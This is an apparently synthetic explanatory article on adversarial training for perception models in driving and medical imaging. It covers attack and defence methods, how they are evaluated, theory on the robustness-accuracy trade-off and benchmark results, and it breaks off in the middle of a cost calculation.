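# Adversarial training for perception in driving and medical imaging: robustness gained and accuracy lost

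## How adversarial training works and how its results are measured

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples, and the alterations are often too faint for a person to notice. The method generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns, and trains it on them with their correct labels. Perception systems, meaning models that find pedestrians in a camera frame or signs of disease in a scan, are natural candidates because their errors can injure people.

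Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained classifiers on PathMNIST, a public set of small tissue-slide images. On unaltered test images, the normally trained classifier scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. Under attack, the normal classifier fell to about zero, while the adversarially trained classifiers for the study's five medical datasets kept between 57% and 74%. A hospital that is never attacked would see only the loss of 12 points. Some theorists argue that no training method can avoid the loss entirely. Whether a model that resists attack is worth using despite being less accurate on ordinary roads or scans depends on how much resistance the training adds, which is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy.

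Other defences include input cleaning, which filters the image before it reaches the model without changing the model, and attack detection, which tries to recognise and reject altered images. Certified defences provide a mathematical proof that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given image.

### What the models output, and how testers score it

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, such as "stop sign" for a photo of a road sign or "pneumonia" for an X-ray. It computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, kerb or cyclist in a street scene, or as tumour or healthy tissue in a medical scan.

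The simplest metric for classifiers is accuracy, the share of test images that receive the right label. It misleads when one class dominates. If 90 of 100 chest X-rays are healthy, a model that labels every image healthy scores 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the same model scores 50%. The PathMNIST figures above are balanced accuracies for this reason. Medical papers also report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random ranking gives 0.5.

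Detection and segmentation metrics measure how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. A detector's box commonly counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises precision across the full range of recall, and AP50 is AP with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Segmentation papers usually report mIoU, the mean IoU over classes or images. Medical papers often report the Dice score instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas.

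Clean accuracy is a model's performance, by whatever metric, on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is its performance on the same inputs after a stated attack. The accuracy lost is the clean accuracy of a comparable normally trained model minus that of the adversarially trained one. In the PathMNIST case, it was 12.47 points.

### What the attacker may do

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. The most common threat model allows a small change to every pixel, while others allow something visible, such as a patch on a road sign. In the most common model, the perturbation budget ε limits the change to any single colour value. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one.

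An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 may move anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, because attack programs clip the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Eight steps are about 3% of the scale. The attacker may move every value at once, though. An image in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use as a standard test bed, has 3,072 values with up to 17 settings each. Nobody can try all the combinations, so the strength of an attack depends on how well it searches. (Papers also write this budget as ε = 8 or, rounded, as 0.031.)

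A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must either query the model repeatedly or build the altered image on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target model.

### One step, many steps, several attacks

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation, carried through to the input, measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

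The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Each pixel value moves up or down by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The authors used a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m to explain why such small changes do damage. If every input changes by ε and all the changes push the output in the same direction, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

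A single step relies on the slope at the original image, and the slope may change within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Measured robustness depends on the attack used. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in several ways at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy was 86.0% when the attacker instead built the images on a normally trained copy of the network, using seven steps of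 PGD.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings to make results comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients, using only the model's output scores. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

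### The training step

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, the min-max objective:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst permitted change to each image, while the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low despite those changes. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of labelled images, the program runs PGD on every image using the network's current weights. It then feeds the altered images through the network with their original, correct labels and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained its CIFAR-10 model with seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random start, within a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

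Training on random noise is no substitute for searching for the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using an early version of adversarial training that weighted FGSM and clean images equally in the loss. Their normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%. With training on random noise of the same maximum size, the error was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

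If the inner maximum were exact, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the model on the training images, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture has held up fairly well for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a model from that work and measured 44.04% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% in the original evaluation. Mądry and colleagues also found that network size matters, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

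A widely used variant makes the compromise between clean and robust accuracy explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a model makes under attack into two parts: images it already gets wrong, and images it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change pushes them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

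L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise any gap between the model's output on the clean image and its output on the attacked one. The correct label appears only in the first term. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy the training may give up for stability. With a small network on CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues obtained these figures:

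| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robustness by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but adds only 6 points of robustness. An accuracy loss for TRADES should therefore be reported with the β used; Mouton and colleagues, for example, used β = 5.

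### What it costs to compute

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Training against K steps of PGD therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a CIFAR-10 model took 5,418 minutes against seven steps and 780 minutes normally.

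"Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation. It updates the weights with one and the perturbation with the other, and repeats each batch m times so that the perturbation can build up over several steps. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the model reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the slower method.

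*Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that "free" adversarial training still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where standard training can finish in minutes. The method remains in use, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). Li, Chen and Hu (2023) used it in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* to limit the computation needed to train detectors.

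Training against a single FGSM step takes even less computation, but it can fail in a way that a careless test would miss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed clean accuracy. The model has learned to handle the exact perturbations it trained on. In the paper's tests with FGSM at other perturbation sizes, such a model did well at some sizes and badly at others, including sizes smaller than the one used in training. The paper's own method varies the step size to prevent this.

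### Why a robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy under a given attack is the share of images on which that attack fails. This is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share on which every permitted change fails, because a better attack may succeed on more images. Only a proof can give a lower bound. Croce and Hein give a rare example with both bounds, an MNIST model that scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Most adversarially trained models have only an upper bound.

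Reported robust accuracy can be much too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy fell by at least 15 points for all six with clean accuracy above 90%, which had seemed to avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. One of them, with 92.82% clean accuracy, fell from a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% to 26.93%.

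When PGD misses adversarial examples that exist, the cause is often an uninformative gradient. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is nearly flat when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and in computer arithmetic its gradient can round to exactly zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with logits this large. Their improved PGD, using cross-entropy, reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD work again. The model's developers had not been misled, as they had reported 43.17%. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions maximises a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling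 cannot flatten.

Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, and some defences rely on it almost entirely. Zhang and colleagues list five defences on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy later attacks reduced to between 0% and 15%. Shafahi and colleagues note that a gradient-free attack should not beat PGD on a well-behaved model, so if random search does beat it, that suggests masking. Another sign is that a model resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though the white-box attacker knows more. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this for models trained on FGSM examples.

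A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence and optimises against the defended model. AutoAttack is generic, and Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test. Sometimes a small change to a standard attack is enough to break a defence. Li and colleagues re-examined a detector whose developers claimed 41.5 AP50 under attack. The original evaluation had used PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. With the same budget and steps a quarter of that size, AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. The defence relied on a component that distinguished clean images from attacked ones, and an attack with several small steps evaded it. Here too, the clean score was suspiciously high, at 75.4 AP50 compared with 76.2 for normal training and 54.8 for plain adversarial training of the same detector.

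Detectors pose a further difficulty because their loss adds an error for the class of each object to an error for the position of its box, and an attacker can increase either. In tests by Li and colleagues, plain adversarial training left a more modern detector, Faster R-CNN, with 19.0 AP50 when the attack targeted classes and 40.3 when it targeted boxes. They used three versions of 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack, which is slow on detectors and partly specific to classification. Robust AP50 figures like these come from a narrower range of attacks than AutoAttack figures for classifiers, and may fall further under stronger attacks.

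## Theoretical arguments on whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and theorists disagree about why. Some argue that the drop is inherent in the data and that no training method can avoid it, because the most accurate classifier has to rely on patterns that an attacker can reverse. Others argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but that current methods fail to find it or have too little data to learn it.

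### A toy model in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem with a provable trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features has a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

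With p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and d = 1,000, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 1,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.1 in the direction of the label but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.032. The mean is then more than three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

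Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.2. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 against the label moves its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, so the weak features look exactly as they do in the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift moves the strong feature from ±1 to ±0.8 without changing its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95%. Without an attack, this robust classifier is about 5 points less accurate than the averaging classifier.

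The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε ≥ 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The tradeoff comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. On clean data these are the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier must follow the weak features. Under attack, inputs that look the same occur 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right on them. Because the classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, each point of clean accuracy it gives up on these inputs can gain it 19 points under attack.

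More data or a larger network would not help, since even the most accurate classifier possible is vulnerable. With a smaller perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, however, the averaging classifier still scores 94% under attack.

The argument therefore applies to real images only if the best clean accuracy depends on features weaker than the attacker's budget and the stronger features are imperfect. The second condition looks doubtful for a nearby car or stop sign, because its shape and colour differ from the background by far more than 8 of 255 steps over many pixels. A distant pedestrian at dusk and a scan on which early disease shows only as a slight change in brightness or texture fit better. If the stronger features alone gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, p would be 0.8 and the loss of accuracy in the toy model would be 20 points. However, the theorem does not give p or η for real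 images, so it cannot be used to predict the size of the loss in practice.

### Natural error and boundary error

The TRADES loss rests on the split, described in the previous section, between inputs that a model already gets wrong and inputs that only an attack makes it get wrong. Zhang and colleagues write the split as an exact equation:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

Here R_rob is the error under attack, R_nat the natural error and R_bdy the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, where the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier for clean data has a boundary within reach of every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary at all, and is wrong half the time. The decomposition also applies to the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues:

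| Data and classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, perfect on clean data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripes, always the same answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Toy model, average of weak features | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Toy model, strong feature only | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The equation holds for any classifier on any data, so it cannot by itself show that a trade-off exists. The trade-off in the example arises because the stripes are so narrow that a permitted change can move a point into a region where the other label is correct. At ε = 8/255, a permitted change seems unlikely to alter the correct label of most road objects. For example, it would not turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

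Robustness can conflict with accuracy when a medical sign is faint. Suppose a lesion is 5 steps brighter than the tissue around it. With a budget of 8, an attacker can darken it by 5 and produce the scan of a healthy patient. Even with a budget of 3, darkening the lesion by 3 and brightening the same spot on the healthy scan by 2 gives two identical images with different correct labels, so no human or model could label both correctly. A budget taken from experiments on photographs may therefore require a medical model to ignore the sign it is supposed to find.

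### Nonrobust features

The toy model's weak features are invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain similar ones. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For an image x with label y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is nonrobust. In the toy model with ε = 0.2, the attack lowers each weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1 and the strong feature's from 0.9 to 0.7.

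Their main experiment tested whether such features carry real information. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose another class at random, altered the image slightly until a normally trained model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A new model trained normally on this set still scored 63.3% on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training on the original set.

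A second version of the experiment answers the objection that the alteration might have added a little visible information about the new class. A fixed rule set each new label from the old one, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, and the model still reached 43.7% accuracy.

Later work disputes how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* itself allows for adversarial examples with other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether nonrobust features are useful in general. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

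The argument also does not show that robustness must lower accuracy, because training a model to ignore a useful pattern lowers its accuracy only if the remaining patterns cannot make up for it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting in which normal training picks up nonrobust features, even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and adversarial training finds it.

How much accuracy adversarial training costs on medical images depends largely on what the nonrobust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Adversarial training may suppress real diagnostic evidence if a faint lesion is a feature of this kind, but losing features that are traces of a particular scanner might do no harm in another hospital. Mouton and colleagues have since found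 useful nonrobust features in biomedical images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) argues that telling similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, requires a model to respond to small differences, which can let smaller attacks succeed. Grading a disease into adjacent stages poses the same problem, but separating cars from pedestrians mostly does not.

### Whether robust learning needs more data

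Another explanation is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more examples to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one per class. They chose the overlap so that one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness to a budget ε, within a certain range, the required number of examples n satisfies

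c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than guessing. If the formula carried over to images, doubling their width and height would quadruple d and roughly double the data needed.

This claim is weaker than that of Tsipras and colleagues. In the Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on enough examples can be at least 99% accurate both with and without an attack, so robustness requires more data, and the loss of accuracy disappears once there is enough.

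The extra data requirement also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each altered value back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack in this model, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits behave this way because they are nearly black and white. Road scenes and scans have continuous brightness values, and rounding a scan to black and white would erase a faint lesion. The Gaussian model is therefore closer to these images, although neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent and the number of pixels overstates the real dimension.

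Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified all of its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Such a gap suggests too little training data, or a method that uses the data badly.

### The case that classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, rejected the idea of an inherent trade-off. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance means the largest difference in any single colour value. For such data, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the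 others, so its classification stays the same.

They then measured the separation in four image sets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three of the 73,257 images that were duplicate or noisy. They concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods.

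The theorem is sound, but the measurement supports the conclusion less well than it appears to, because two different photographs almost always differ strongly at some pixel, whatever their classes. In the toy model, with the numbers used above, two random points from opposite classes lie within 2ε = 0.4 of each other with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Any dataset drawn from the model would therefore pass the separation test, even though no classifier for it can be both robust and 99% accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that the toy distribution is not r-separated, because its Gaussians extend without limit and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. They also acknowledge that what is measured on a sample may not hold for the whole distribution.

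The same difficulty would arise with scans. X-rays of two patients differ by far more than 8 steps at the edge of some rib, even when the disease changes only a faint spot. Diagnosis depends on whether that spot survives the attack, which the distance between whole images does not measure. Separation is more believable for clear road signs because the difference between the classes is large. Yang and colleagues tested neither domain and warned that self-driving needs robustness to much more than small pixel changes.

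Their evidence on generalisation is stronger. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on training images and 83.51% on test images, a gap of 16 points compared with 6 for normal training. On attacked images, the gap was 50 points. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES with β = 6 raised robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.69%. Part of the problem therefore lies in the training, although the model with dropout was still 9 points less accurate on clean images than a normally trained one.

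### How correct extra data can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists and every added example has the right label. In essence, their example has two inputs, and the true output equals the first, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. It starts with no information about either input, so both weights are 0. After it receives one correct example in which both inputs and the output are 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is further from its own. Clean error rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary data.

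With enough data, the two weights would be correct and the loss in accuracy would vanish. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did shrink as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reducing it when there were many. Both findings may fit a single curve of the gap against training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theory by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first widens and then closes as data increases. For an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with infinite data.

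Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels these images, and adversarial training then uses them alongside the original labelled set. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the accuracy loss in noise-free linear regression. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images in this way raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised the clean accuracy of normal training from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

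These arguments all assume that no permitted change to the input alters the correct answer. Raghunathan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that imperceptible changes do not affect people, so humans are already robust and accurate classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. The human example is persuasive for a stop sign in daylight, but weaker for a scan on which the largest permitted change exceeds the contrast of the lesion, or where a model is useful because it finds signs that radiologists miss.

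### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the boundaries of the best robust classifier and the most accurate classifier in two-class problems where the classifier may take any shape. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the distance between the boundaries is at most a constant times the perturbation budget ε. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. A small budget therefore moves the boundary only a little. How much accuracy is lost depends on how many inputs lie between the boundaries, and borderline scans may be common there.

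Morris and colleagues describe the trade-off found by Tsipras and colleagues as applying to linear classifiers, but that theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues' result requires smoothly varying data, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model jumps between −1 and +1. The number of examples needed for the finite-data version of the newer result grows roughly as (1/ε)^(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 9,000 digits, so the guarantee has no direct practical use.

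*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training lowers the accuracy of a simplified transformer that classifies points from overlapping Gaussian clouds, even with unlimited data, except in a special case where the loss is zero. As in the toy model, the overlap between the classes matters. Clearly visible vehicles and signs overlap little, while early disease and normal variation may overlap a lot.

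*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when each faces its hardest data distribution. This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, who compared the two on a single distribution where ordinary learning is exceptionally easy. The newer result describes how fast a learner approaches the best available robust classifier, but does not establish that this classifier is as accurate on clean images as the best ordinary one. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee by combining models trained on random resamples of the data, and notes that ordinary adversarial training overfits severely.

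The accuracy cost may also depend on model size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) links the size of the model family to the stability of a classifier that closely fits its training data, so a small network on a vehicle's computer might lose more accuracy than a large one.

Further experiments suggest that the training method causes some of the accuracy loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked at CIFAR-10 training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to fool the model. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robustness and, at a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Some of the usual accuracy loss therefore brings no gain in robustness. This unnecessary loss could be larger for medical scans if borderline cases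 are common among them.

Much of the lost accuracy may come from requiring a model to withstand the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes this requirement so that a model must withstand all but a small fraction ρ of the permitted changes. For some classes of problems, a model can do this with no more data than ordinary learning needs and lose almost no clean accuracy, however small ρ is. Similarly, if each feature in the toy model moves by a random amount of up to 0.2 in either direction, accuracy stays at 99.9% because the shifts cancel in the average. Sensor noise is more like these random shifts than like an attack. Fog and a change of scanner fit neither description well, because they alter many pixels in the same direction, but nobody chooses that direction to cause an error.

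## The measured accuracy cost in image classification

Theory does not predict how many points of accuracy a real model will lose, so researchers have to measure it. Most of the measurements come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. It lists each model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the model would have reached with normal training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that figure for 186 models that classify photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) or ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes).

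### How the reference changes the result

Bunzel compared every robust model with several normally trained ones, including the best on record for the dataset and one with the same architecture. Where no normal accuracy existed for an architecture, Bunzel used a related one. The last three columns give the average loss in percentage points:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best normal model | Loss against same or related architecture | Loss, exact matches only |
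|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image lets each value change by about 2.3 on a 0-to-255 scale, which helps to explain the smaller loss in accuracy.

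On ImageNet, the measured accuracy loss is 8.5 or 17.9 points, depending on which normally trained model is the reference. The larger figure uses the best such model, CoCa from 2022, which scores 91.0%. CoCa combines images with text, so comparing it with an adversarially trained network of another design mixes the effect of the training with that of the architecture. The 8.5-point figure comes closer to isolating the effect of the training, and it suits a team whose hardware or existing software already determines the network. For a buyer who could deploy any model, the loss is closer to 17.9 points.

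Compared with normally trained models of the same architecture, the 30 robust ImageNet models range from a loss of 20.5 points in clean accuracy to a gain of 0.4. The robust models' average clean accuracy rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best clean accuracy of normally trained models rose only from 90.2% to 91.0%.

VanillaBench is a preprint by a single author, and its newest robust models date from 2024. It takes its normal accuracies from published papers and model libraries, so the training recipes differ. Only 90 of its 184 architecture comparisons use an exact match, including all 30 on ImageNet. The paper's tables are more trustworthy than its figure captions. One caption puts every CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give an average of 87.5%.

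The 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The largest single loss in that comparison is 34.48 points, which fits a WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width) with 60.86% clean accuracy only if the normal reference is 95.34%. Bunzel gives that figure for a related network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 100. On CIFAR-100, a normal WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75%. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them.

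A useful check is to train the same network normally and adversarially under the same conditions. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 normally and with PGD at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 95.37% to 86.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.38% to 60.24% on CIFAR-100. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests both kinds of model under one protocol, reports similar CIFAR-100 accuracies of 79.43% for normal training and 61.11% for PGD training. Plain adversarial training of this network lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100. The VanillaBench averages, by contrast, include models that used extra data or better methods.

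### How common attacks must be to justify the loss

Bunzel compares a 2-point loss in accuracy to an insurance premium that a company might accept, and warns that a 10-point loss could make a model unusable. Whether the smaller loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The calculation below uses Bunzel's averages but is not part of VanillaBench.

Suppose that an attacker alters a share a of all inputs. Adversarial training loses L points of accuracy on the unaltered inputs and gains G points on the altered ones. If every error costs the same, the training pays when a · G is larger than (1 − a) · L, which means

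a > L / (L + G)

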